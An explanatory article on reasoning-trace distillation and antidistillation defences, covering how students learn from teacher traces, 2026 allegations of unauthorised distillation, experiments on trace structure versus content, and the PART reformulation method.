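# Defending against model distillation by modifying reasoning traces

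## What is reasoning distillation, and why hinder it?

Reasoning distillation means training one language model (the student) on worked solutions written by another (the teacher). The distiller is the party that collects the solutions and trains the student. Reasoning models are natural teachers because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that a student can gain a great deal from these steps, using a fraction of the computation needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

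Companies that sell access to reasoning models often forbid customers to distil them, and distillation against the owner's wishes is called unauthorised distillation. The large providers mostly respond by hiding the reasoning steps or showing a summary of them. A smaller body of research studies how to change the steps before anyone sees them, so that a person can still follow the reasoning but a model trained on it learns less. Any change to a teacher's outputs for that purpose is called antidistillation.

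### A problem, a trace and an answer

Take a school problem. A train leaves at 9:40, arrives at 12:25 and averages 80 km/h; how far does it travel? A reasoning model might write this:

> From 9:40 to 12:40 would be 3 hours. The train arrives 15 minutes before that, so the journey takes 2 hours 45 minutes, or 2.75 hours. 80 × 2.75 = 220. Check: 3 hours would give 240 km, and a quarter of an hour less takes off 20 km, so 220 is right.
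>
> Answer: 220 km

The last line is the final answer, and everything above it is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. The trace includes the trick of overshooting to a round number of hours and stepping back, the conversion to decimal hours, and the habit of checking the result by another method, none of which appear in "220 km". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, gives the same reason for guarding the traces of the company's own models, which can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

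A model writes such text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. In the notation of Savani and colleagues, the tokens so far are $x_{1:t}$, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next,

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After "80 × 2.75 =" a good model might give "220" a probability of 0.95 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The teacher has weights $\theta_T$ and the student has weights $\theta_S$. The two need not be the same size or design, and the student is often much smaller.

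### How the student trains

The distiller sends the teacher a problem $q$, records the trace $r$ and the answer $a$, and joins them into one sequence of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The most direct use of that sequence is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the distiller adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta_S) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\theta_S).$$

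At each position, the student model receives the problem and the teacher's text so far, and assigns a probability to the token the teacher wrote next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least probable tokens contribute most. The distiller averages this loss over all the solutions in the collection.

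Training lowers the loss in small steps. Savani and colleagues write the step for a single token as

$$\theta^{+} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta),$$

which moves the weights a little way (the size of the move is $\eta$) in the direction that makes the teacher's token more probable.

These formulas don't depend on whether the solution is correct. If the trace contains a wrong step, SFT makes the student more likely to write that step, which is one of the weaknesses antidistillation methods try to exploit. The trace also contributes more terms to the sum than the answer does, because it is longer. If a solution has 90 tokens of trace and 3 of answer, about 97% of the terms come from the trace. SFT needs only the teacher's text, so it works even if the teacher's weights and token probabilities stay secret.

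Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently. The student gets a problem with no worked solution, writes several attempts of its own, and a checker marks each one (for the train problem, by comparing the final answer with 220). Training then makes the correct attempts more likely. In the simplest version the step looks like the one above, except that $y$ is now the student's own text and a reward $R(y)$, say 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, multiplies the gradient:

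$$\theta^{+} = \theta + \eta\,R(y)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log p(y\mid q;\theta).$$

A student that never solves a problem learns nothing from RL, since every reward is zero, so developers commonly run SFT before RL. This order matters to a defender because a distiller who has trained a student on altered traces can still go on to RL. The distiller can grade the student's attempts using the teacher's final answers, which the defender wants to leave intact for honest customers.

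The teacher can help with RL in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Anthropic's model Claude grade responses against a rubric, so that Claude supplied the reward. Anthropic also describes distillers who used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL. Altering traces does little against either practice, because the distiller needs only the grade or the task and can ignore the reasoning.

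### The defender's problem

The defender runs the teacher and applies some function $f$ that turns the trace $r$ into an altered trace $r' = f(q, r)$. Write $S_r$ for a student trained on the original traces, $S_{r'}$ for the same student trained on the altered ones, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ for the share of test problems that a model solves. The defender wants

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{r'}) < \mathrm{Acc}(S_r),\qquad a' = a,\qquad U(r') \approx U(r),$$

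where $a'$ is the answer that the user receives and $U$ is the usefulness of the trace to somebody who reads it.

The inequality is a weak requirement. Suppose a student solves 30% of the test problems before distillation (the undistilled baseline), 60% after training on the original traces and 50% after training on the altered ones. The defence satisfies the inequality, but the student is still 20 percentage points above its baseline. A stricter criterion would require $\mathrm{Acc}(S_{r'})$ to be at or below the undistilled baseline, so that the distiller wasted the money spent on collecting the traces.

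There is no agreed way to measure $U$. Savani and colleagues give the defender two goals. "Non-distillability" requires the inequality above to hold on a task the defender chooses. "Nominal utility" requires the altered tokens to remain probable under the teacher's ordinary distribution. A computer can calculate this probability, but it is only a proxy for usefulness, because a text can be probable token by token and still mislead a reader.

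How hard it is to meet the condition on the answer depends on when the defender changes the trace. If the defender rewrites the trace after the teacher finishes its solution, the defender can copy the original answer across. Other methods interfere while the teacher is writing, so it produces $r'$ instead of $r$. The answer then follows from the altered steps and may be wrong. Researchers therefore report teacher accuracy, the share of problems that the teacher answers correctly with the defence switched on.

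This is not an ordinary optimisation problem, because the defender does not control the distiller's choices and usually does not know them. The distiller chooses the questions, decides how many times to ask each one, picks the student, throws away traces that look odd, and mixes in data from elsewhere. Since the student is unknown, the defender usually designs the defence against a proxy student, a model that it owns. Only experiments can show whether damage to the proxy carries over to a different student. Distillers may also be looking for the defence. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI from September 2026, reports that the companies it accuses run quality checks meant to detect countermeasures and spread their requests over several providers.

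### Reasons to defend

Distillation itself is ordinary practice. Anthropic, in complaining about distillation by others, acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Savani and colleagues note that OpenAI sells distillation as a service through its API (the interface through which customers' programs query a model). Developers object when competitors distil their models without permission.

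Part of that objection is financial. A developer pays for the research and computation, and a distiller can obtain some of the result much faster and at much lower cost. Savani and colleagues therefore say that releasing full traces forfeits intellectual property. Not everyone sympathizes with the companies that make this complaint. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends distillation as a principle of open-source development, and several of the companies that complain face lawsuits over their own use of other people's work.

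The other main reason is safety. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and often run filters around them. Worked solutions to maths and programming problems contain the skill but hardly any of the refusals, and a student can't learn the filters from a trace because they are separate software. OpenAI also worries that if a model helps customers find and fix weaknesses in their own software, a student trained on enough of these innocent outputs may acquire skills that also serve an attacker. If so, a teacher that refuses every harmful request can still pass on a harmful capability.

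The strength of the safety argument depends on what distillers do after distillation. They can still train the student model to refuse harmful requests or put filters around it. Anthropic's claim that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards is a prediction about what distillers will choose to do as much as about the technology.

Savani and colleagues mention that the threat of distillation also harms everyone, including people with no interest in it, because it gives providers a reason to summarise traces, hide token probabilities and generally restrict what users can see. This is perhaps the best argument for altering traces rather than hiding them. A provider that only wants to stop distillers can hide the reasoning, so altering it is worthwhile only if showing it has some value.

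### The allegations of 2026

Most of the public evidence about unauthorised distillation comes from the companies that complain about it, so the figures below may reflect their interests.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, though Anthropic says both DeepSeek and Moonshot specifically targeted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributes the campaigns "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. OpenAI and Google also made complaints that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of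 stealing their data*. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese developers had already moved beyond collecting chains of thought to longer pipelines that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and a form of preference training. If that is right, a defence that spoils reasoning traces disrupts only part of the process. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" against its models.

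OpenAI made its most detailed accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, which describes an organised attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. On 24 and 25 July alone, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity among more than 15,000 users, as The Tribune reported. OpenAI attributes a core cluster of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but leaves open whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation. Tom's Hardware notes in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI published no success rate and no count of the users linked to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) observes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

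The American government took the companies' side in a joint advisory (AA26-251A) from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published on 8 September according to a WaterISAC notice (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but this conflicts with the release dates, since R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year.

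In July, according to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation, while Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge whether his company's models were among K3's teachers. The agencies have since said that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant quantity of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Independent evidence is weaker. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations gave open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the first few words of hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and examined how the models continued them. On certain prompts, Kimi K3 in particular produced continuations strikingly similar to the original traces. The researchers warned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", as The Indian Express reported. Their caution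 seems right, because K3 could have picked up the resemblance from traces that somebody else had collected and passed on, and comparing texts cannot show whether that happened. The results do count against the idea that all reasoning models end up writing alike, since a DeepSeek model and an American one, Inkling, showed no such similarity to the Claude model.

Providers are already acting on the threat. By November OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. The suggested alterations include stylistic inconsistencies and correct information reached through different reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities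 from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

That advice works only if the provider knows whom to suspect. Anthropic describes resellers who mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A provider that cannot tell distillers from other customers has to give both the altered trace. Anthropic says it wants safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

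## What does a student model learn from a reasoning trace?

Before altering a trace, a defender has to guess which parts of it students learn from. A trace has content (its facts, numbers and calculations) and structure (the way later steps use earlier results, revisit mistakes and check conclusions). If students learn mainly from content, planting errors should make the trace poor training data. If they learn mainly from structure, they can still learn from a trace full of errors, and the defender has to disrupt the order of the steps while keeping the trace understandable to human readers.

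### What clean traces add

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much a student gains from intact traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that ordinarily writes short solutions, on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek's R1. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. The gain in programming was smaller, from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench. After training, the student wrote much longer solutions and often changed direction with phrases like "Wait, but" and "Alternatively".

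The 17,000 examples probably don't contain much new mathematics. The student also did about as well when the researchers trained fewer than 5% of its parameters with LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method that earlier work had found poorly suited to teaching new knowledge. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the student mostly learned a way of reasoning.

Their comparison with repeated guessing supports this. On a set of olympiad problems, the trained students did roughly as well as untrained ones with 2 to 16 attempts per problem and a perfect checker to pick the best attempt. So the traces may mainly help a model find solutions on the first attempt that it could already find occasionally. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from the same traces.

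### Errors and disorder

To separate content from structure, Li and colleagues trained the same student on differently altered versions of 4,618 correct maths traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another open-weight reasoning model.

Three of the alterations changed content. The researchers substituted an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer, replaced some or all of the digits with random ones, or removed reflection phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". The other three changed structure. The researchers used a language model to split each trace into steps at each backtrack, self-check or change of approach, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from correct solutions to other problems. These structural changes applied only to the thinking, not to the worked solution that follows it in each example.

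| Traces used for training | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of four maths tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled baseline) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Clean | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All reflection phrases removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7 | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
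| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with foreign ones | 10.0 | 44.5 |

(The researchers print an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Training on clean traces raises the student's average score by about 12 points. Students trained on wrong answers keep 73% of that gain, and those trained on traces without reflection phrases keep 72%. Shuffling all the steps leaves only 16% of the gain, and deleting or replacing them all leaves the student worse than before training. These results are fairly strong evidence that structure matters more than content for this student.

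The further claim that content has "minimal impact" is too strong, because losing a quarter of the gain is not trivial. But some of that loss may be noise. The average score was 62.3 after removing 20% of the reflection phrases and 65.9 after removing 50%, which is hard to explain unless scores vary by several points between training runs. On AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 13.3-point drop from shuffling two thirds of the steps amounts to four problems.

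The damage also depends on how many steps are altered. When the researchers altered only a third of them, the average stayed between 62.3 and 63.7 for all three structural changes, about the same as with wrong answers. A defender who moves only a few steps around can therefore expect little protection. But the researchers chose the steps at random, so these experiments don't rule out that a few sentences, which some researchers call thought anchors, matter far more than the rest.

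The collapse to 2.7% when all digits are random is the odd result in the table. Random errors probably cancel out during training. If the researchers replace 70% of the digits with random ones, the true digit appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and another 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The student can still learn which digit is most probable. When every digit is random, all ten are equally probable and the student learns to write nonsense. If this explanation is right, a defender who plants errors should make them consistent, since a student can average out scattered ones.

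Students trained on structurally altered traces picked up the mannerisms of reasoning without the benefit. Over 92% of the solutions from students trained on shuffled traces opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on foreign steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used 45 times as many reflection phrases as before training and wrote nine times as much text, but it averaged 53.5%, slightly below the undistilled baseline.

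### Learning from wrong solutions

The finding about wrong answers has held up well. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. Of these solutions, 22,222 had the right answer and 25,778 had a wrong one. The researchers then trained students from the Qwen and Llama families on one set or the other. In maths, students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained only on correct ones, and kept 94.7% of the gain from distillation. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the two groups differed by about one percentage point on average.

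Yu and colleagues found evidence that the students were not memorising solutions. Memorising wrong solutions should have hurt the students most on the problems they trained on. But a Qwen student with 4 billion weights improved by 21.5 points on the problems for which it had seen only wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 points for its counterpart trained on correct solutions. Larger students also improved about as much when they trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.

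The variety of problems also mattered little. With the total number of solutions held roughly constant, student models learned about as much from 500 problems as from 16,000. This makes it harder for a provider to spot distillers by the breadth of their questions, because a distiller can ask the same few hundred questions many times.

These results are limited evidence about defences, because a long solution with a wrong answer may contain a single slip and otherwise be sensible. Students evidently tolerate the mistakes a teacher makes naturally, but a defender could plant errors that are more systematic or that fall at the most important steps. Yu and colleagues confirm that correctness matters little, but they did not shuffle or delete steps, so they did not test whether structure matters instead. They note two dissenting views. Chandra and colleagues argue that the distribution of the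 training data matters most, which also gives correctness a smaller role but competes with structure as the explanation. Feng and colleagues argue that simply making traces longer, or adding more review steps, hurts performance.

A student's accuracy can also improve while its reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for students trained on medical reasoning, the error rate in steps that propose possible diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8% after distillation. A student can wrongly rule out a disease and still choose the right answer, for example if a later step makes up for the mistake or the disease was never the right option. The experiments by Li and Yu mainly measure accuracy, which cannot reveal such errors.

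### Why order should matter

The theory of transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, suggests a reason students are so sensitive to order. To produce a token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the results of the one below, so the number of layers (the depth) limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it has to write something. Once it writes a result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next calculation can start again from the first layer.

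Li, Liu and colleagues made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They showed that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can compute anything a circuit of $T$ logic gates can, if it writes $T$ intermediate tokens. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate at a time and reads it back as an input to later gates. Without intermediate tokens, the transformer can solve only problems in a much smaller class called $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed and whose size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Even telling whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones falls outside this class.

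A few written steps don't help much. Li, Liu and colleagues show that the transformer stays within $\mathsf{AC}^0$ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion under somewhat different assumptions, and finds real gains on sequential problems when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length.

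A small arithmetic problem shows how this affects a student. A shop receives 14 boxes of 24 pens, throws away 18 broken pens and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does it fill? In the normal order, the trace is:

> 14 × 24 = 336 pens. 336 − 18 = 318 good pens. 318 ÷ 6 = 53 bags.

Each new number requires one operation, and the numbers that go into it are already on the page. Now move the last step to the front:

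> 318 ÷ 6 = 53 bags. 14 × 24 = 336 pens. 336 − 18 = 318 good pens.

A person can quickly work out the correct order because all three steps are visible at once, but a student in training has to predict the text from left to right. To predict the first number, 318, from the question alone, it would have to multiply 14 by 24 and subtract 18 without writing out the steps. If it cannot, SFT still trains it to write some number there. On a new problem, it will then tend to start with a guess, divide it by 6, and write the correct multiplication too late to use the result.

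| Number to predict | Operations needed in normal order | Operations needed in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | 1 | 1 |
| 318 (first appearance) | 1 | 2 |
| 53 | 1 | 1 |

A model with dozens of layers can easily perform one extra operation, so a large student might well manage this problem in either order. The limit matters when a solution has hundreds of steps that depend on one another. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) base part of their defence on this argument by placing conclusions before the steps that lead to them.

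Li, Liu and colleagues also tested the theory by training small transformers on problems that require many calculations in sequence. One problem was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement solved it, while accuracy without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five answers. The researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements but did not let them write these down before answering. Those models failed too, so the benefit came from writing down the intermediate results and not from the extra information in training.

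Distilled students seem to rely on their written reasoning more than other models. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, against 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for full reasoning models. It is therefore plausible that students perform worse when they learn to write their reasoning in an order they can't use.

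The argument explains only part of what happened in the shuffling experiments. The steps there were often separate attempts at a problem or checks on earlier work, and one attempt need not use the numbers from another. Much of the damage probably came from broken references, such as a check on a calculation that has not yet appeared. Students trained on fully shuffled traces fell only to about their undistilled baseline, perhaps because each example ended with an intact worked solution. Although their thinking was incoherent, these students had still seen thousands of solutions in the right order.

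A student model can also learn from the order of the steps in a trace. *BRIDGE* (2026) trains students to put shuffled steps back in their original order before ordinary distillation begins, because a student can restore the order only if it recognises which steps depend on which.

### Good explanations and suitable teachers

A solution that works well for a human reader can be a poor training example for a model. In *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained seven small student models on explanations from GPT-4o, two other language models and human experts. The human solutions to the maths problems were nearly always correct, but students learned more from the language models' solutions, even where those contained more mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that people often leave out the rigorous intermediate steps that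 a student needs. But on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, students learned much more from the human explanations.

Ding and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' work as evidence that traces people easily understand may not suit distillation. This slightly overstates what the work shows, since Chen and colleagues compared explanations by different writers and did not ask anyone how clear they were. Still, a solution that skips obvious steps is often clear to a person but gives a small model less to learn from.

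More detailed explanations help a student model up to a point. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for explanations at six levels of detail. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student Gemma 2B improved from 49.7% with the sparsest explanations to 53.4% with the most detailed. The weaker BLOOM 3B peaked at 23.8% on the third level and fell to 20.9% on the sixth. Length alone did not cause the improvement. Padding sparse explanations with filler lowered Gemma's accuracy by a percentage point, whereas adding detail of about the same length raised it by five.

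Rewriting the explanations in a different format generally had less effect than changing the level of detail. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.4% to 47.1% with explanations in symbolic logic, but only to 52.0% with explanations that began by rephrasing the question. This suggests that new wording alone may not be enough to defend a model. However, these students had at most 3 billion weights and the explanations were about a paragraph long, so the result may not apply to a large student trained on traces of thousands of tokens.

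A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) found that the accuracy of a student based on GPT-3 closely followed that of its teacher. However, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students may learn more from short traces and from small teachers. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that even a little long-trace data can sharply reduce a small student's performance. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than QwQ-32B. Traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also often gave worse results, perhaps because their style was unfamiliar to the students. The researchers found no simple rule based on size or model family that predicts which teacher-student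 pairs will work.

A teacher that reasons more concisely can be worse for the student, even when it is equally capable. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size and almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more concisely. Training with the concise teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. The paper's method combines RL with the teacher's preferences over individual tokens, so the result may not apply to a distiller who has only the teacher's text.

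*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies students that write their own solutions and receive token-by-token guidance from a teacher. It found that a student with 1.7 billion weights could use a concise summary, while one with 0.6 billion needed the full trace. It measured how well the direction of the training signal suited the student, and did not confirm the difference with final accuracy. If the finding holds, a defender's tests on one proxy student could be misleading even about a slightly larger model from the same family.

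## Can reordering and rewording a trace make it teach less?

Shuffling the steps of a trace ruins it for human readers as well as for student models. In October 2025, Ding and colleagues from Xi'an Jiaotong University and Microsoft Research proposed a gentler alternative called PART (information-Preserving Antidistillation Reformulation of reasoning Traces). The teacher writes its solution as usual, then a second model rewrites the trace, turning self-talk into plain statements and moving conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change. The defender also doesn't need a proxy student.

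### The two changes

Self-talk means the first-person, colloquial parts of a trace, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "let's". Suppose a 600-litre tank is half full, a pipe adds 25 litres a minute and a leak removes 5. How long does the tank take to fill? A reasoning model might write:

> Okay, so the tank is half full, which means I need 300 more litres. The pipe adds 25 litres a minute. Wait, there's a leak too, and it removes 5. Let me subtract: 25 − 5 = 20. So the tank gains 20 litres a minute. Hmm, 300 ÷ 20 = 15, so filling the tank takes 15 minutes.

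The rewriting model first removes the self-talk and leaves everything else alone:

> The tank is half full, so it needs 300 more litres. The pipe adds 25 litres a minute. A leak removes 5. 25 − 5 = 20. The tank gains 20 litres a minute. 300 ÷ 20 = 15. Filling the tank takes 15 minutes.

It then picks out a few important sub-conclusions and moves the sentences that state them ahead of the matching calculations:

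> Filling the tank takes 15 minutes. The tank is half full, so it needs 300 more litres. The tank gains 20 litres a minute. The pipe adds 25 litres a minute. A leak removes 5. 25 − 5 = 20. 300 ÷ 20 = 15.

The reordered trace still contains all the numbers. Ding and colleagues compare this order to the way mathematicians state a lemma before proving it, and they think it can even help a reader. But a student model trained on this text has to learn to write "15 minutes" before writing any of the calculation, and a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token.

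This argument has a gap, because the line "300 ÷ 20 = 15" still comes before the final answer. A student that opens with a wrong guess can still work out the right value and answer correctly. The damage depends on how often students stick to their guesses, which Ding and colleagues did not measure.

The moves are also short, because the rewriting model works through the trace one segment at a time and a conclusion can move no further than the start of its segment. In Ding and colleagues' main example, a programming problem about three people with radios, the sentence that moves to the top only restates the task, which a student can do without any hidden calculation. In another example, the conclusion stays at the end, and the rewriting model has removed little more than a "Wait, but". The argument about limited calculation applies only where the moved sentence contains a result that takes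 some work to reach.

The radio example also shows that removing self-talk can change the meaning. In the teacher's trace, any two people are "perhaps" connected through the third. The rewritten trace drops "perhaps" and changes "So" to "Therefore", which turns a tentative thought into a firm claim.

### The gradient argument

Ding and colleagues justify removing self-talk with a calculation of how strongly each token affects training. Before a student model assigns probabilities, it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

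$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the teacher's next token is $y$, the loss at that position is

$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$ for every token except $y$, and $p_y-1$ for $y$ itself. These derivatives make up the gradient, and the sum of their squares is its squared length:

$$\|\nabla_z L\|^2=(p_y-1)^2+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i^2=\sum_i p_i^2+1-2p_y.$$

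With a vocabulary of three tokens, if the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the squared length is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.015. If it gives the teacher's token 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, the squared length is 0.01 + 0.2025 + 0.2025 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.215, which is 81 times as large. Training therefore responds mostly to tokens to which the student gave a low probability.

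Ding and colleagues then checked which tokens in a teacher's traces get a low probability from a student. Many were part of self-talk, and words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed below the average probability throughout training. Self-talk keywords make up about 2.9% of the original traces. If they all behaved like the second example above and all other tokens like the first, they would contribute about 71% of the total squared gradient. The true share must be smaller because many other tokens are also hard to predict, but a few colloquial words could plausibly have a large effect. Ding and colleagues conclude that removing these words disrupts distillation while the reader loses almost nothing.

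The algebra is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. A large gradient on "Hmm" makes the student more likely to write "Hmm", not necessarily better at maths. The word's probability may also stay low just because the word is unpredictable. Suppose the teacher writes "Hmm" 10% of the time at some point in a solution, and each of two other tokens 45% of the time. A perfectly trained student matches those probabilities. Every "Hmm" still produces a squared gradient of 1.215, but the gradients average to zero across solutions, so the student learns nothing more. Ding and colleagues also measured token probabilities only on the original traces. The stiff phrases that replace self-talk, such as "Verification is necessary", may be just as unlikely to the student.

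Earlier evidence fits the gradient argument poorly. The student that Li and colleagues trained without reflection phrases kept most of the gain from distillation. If these phrases dominated training in a way that mattered for accuracy, the student should have lost more of that gain. This suggests that the first change does modest damage by itself, though it doesn't refute the argument, since PART also rewrites other first-person language.

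Another reason self-talk might matter is that it directs the reasoning. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that the sentences with the most influence on the rest of a trace are often plans or reflections such as "Wait, I made a mistake". Removing such a sentence could leave the student without an example of when to backtrack. If so, self-talk isn't as empty as Ding and colleagues claim, and removing it also makes the trace less useful to a reader.

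Style is another candidate. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites Lippmann and Yang's finding that much of students' improvement comes from copying the teacher's style. The implication for PART is unclear, because Lippmann and Yang got better students by giving every example the same systematic framing, and PART's declarative prose is probably more uniform than the traces it replaces.

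### Effects on students

For the main experiment, Ding and colleagues took traces from Bespoke-Stratos-17k, the R1 set that Li and colleagues also used, and had GPT-4o rewrite them. They trained each student once on the original traces and once on the rewritten ones, then tested both versions on MATH-500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They sampled 16 solutions for every AIME problem and four for every other question, which reduces random variation in the scores.

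The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment with OpenThoughts-114k, a larger set of traces.

| Student | Average score, original → PART | Fall in points | Relative fall | AIME 2024, original → PART | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.40 → 25.89 | 6.51 | 20% | 15.00 → 8.75 | 6.25 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.93 → 42.26 | 7.67 | 15% | 32.71 → 22.08 | 10.63 | 32% |
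| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.01 → 35.83 | 10.19 | 22% | 21.04 → 12.29 | 8.75 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.80 → 49.76 | 11.05 | 18% | 43.75 → 25.83 | 17.92 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.76 → 63.65 | 6.12 | 9% | 54.17 → 46.88 | 7.29 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 114k traces | 56.06 → 43.60 | 12.46 | 22% | 46.67 → 28.54 | 18.13 | 39% |

All 24 scores behind these averages fell, which would be very unlikely if PART had no effect. The tests also included larger students than earlier antidistillation work, which Ding and colleagues say used only students with fewer than 4 billion weights.

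The size of the effect is less clear. Ding and colleagues report a "13.5% degradation" for the 32B student on AIME, but this is a relative fall, equal to 7.29 percentage points or about two of the 30 problems. The 14B student lost 17.92 points, or more than five problems. On MATH-500, the 32B student lost only three points, from 92.65% to 89.65%.

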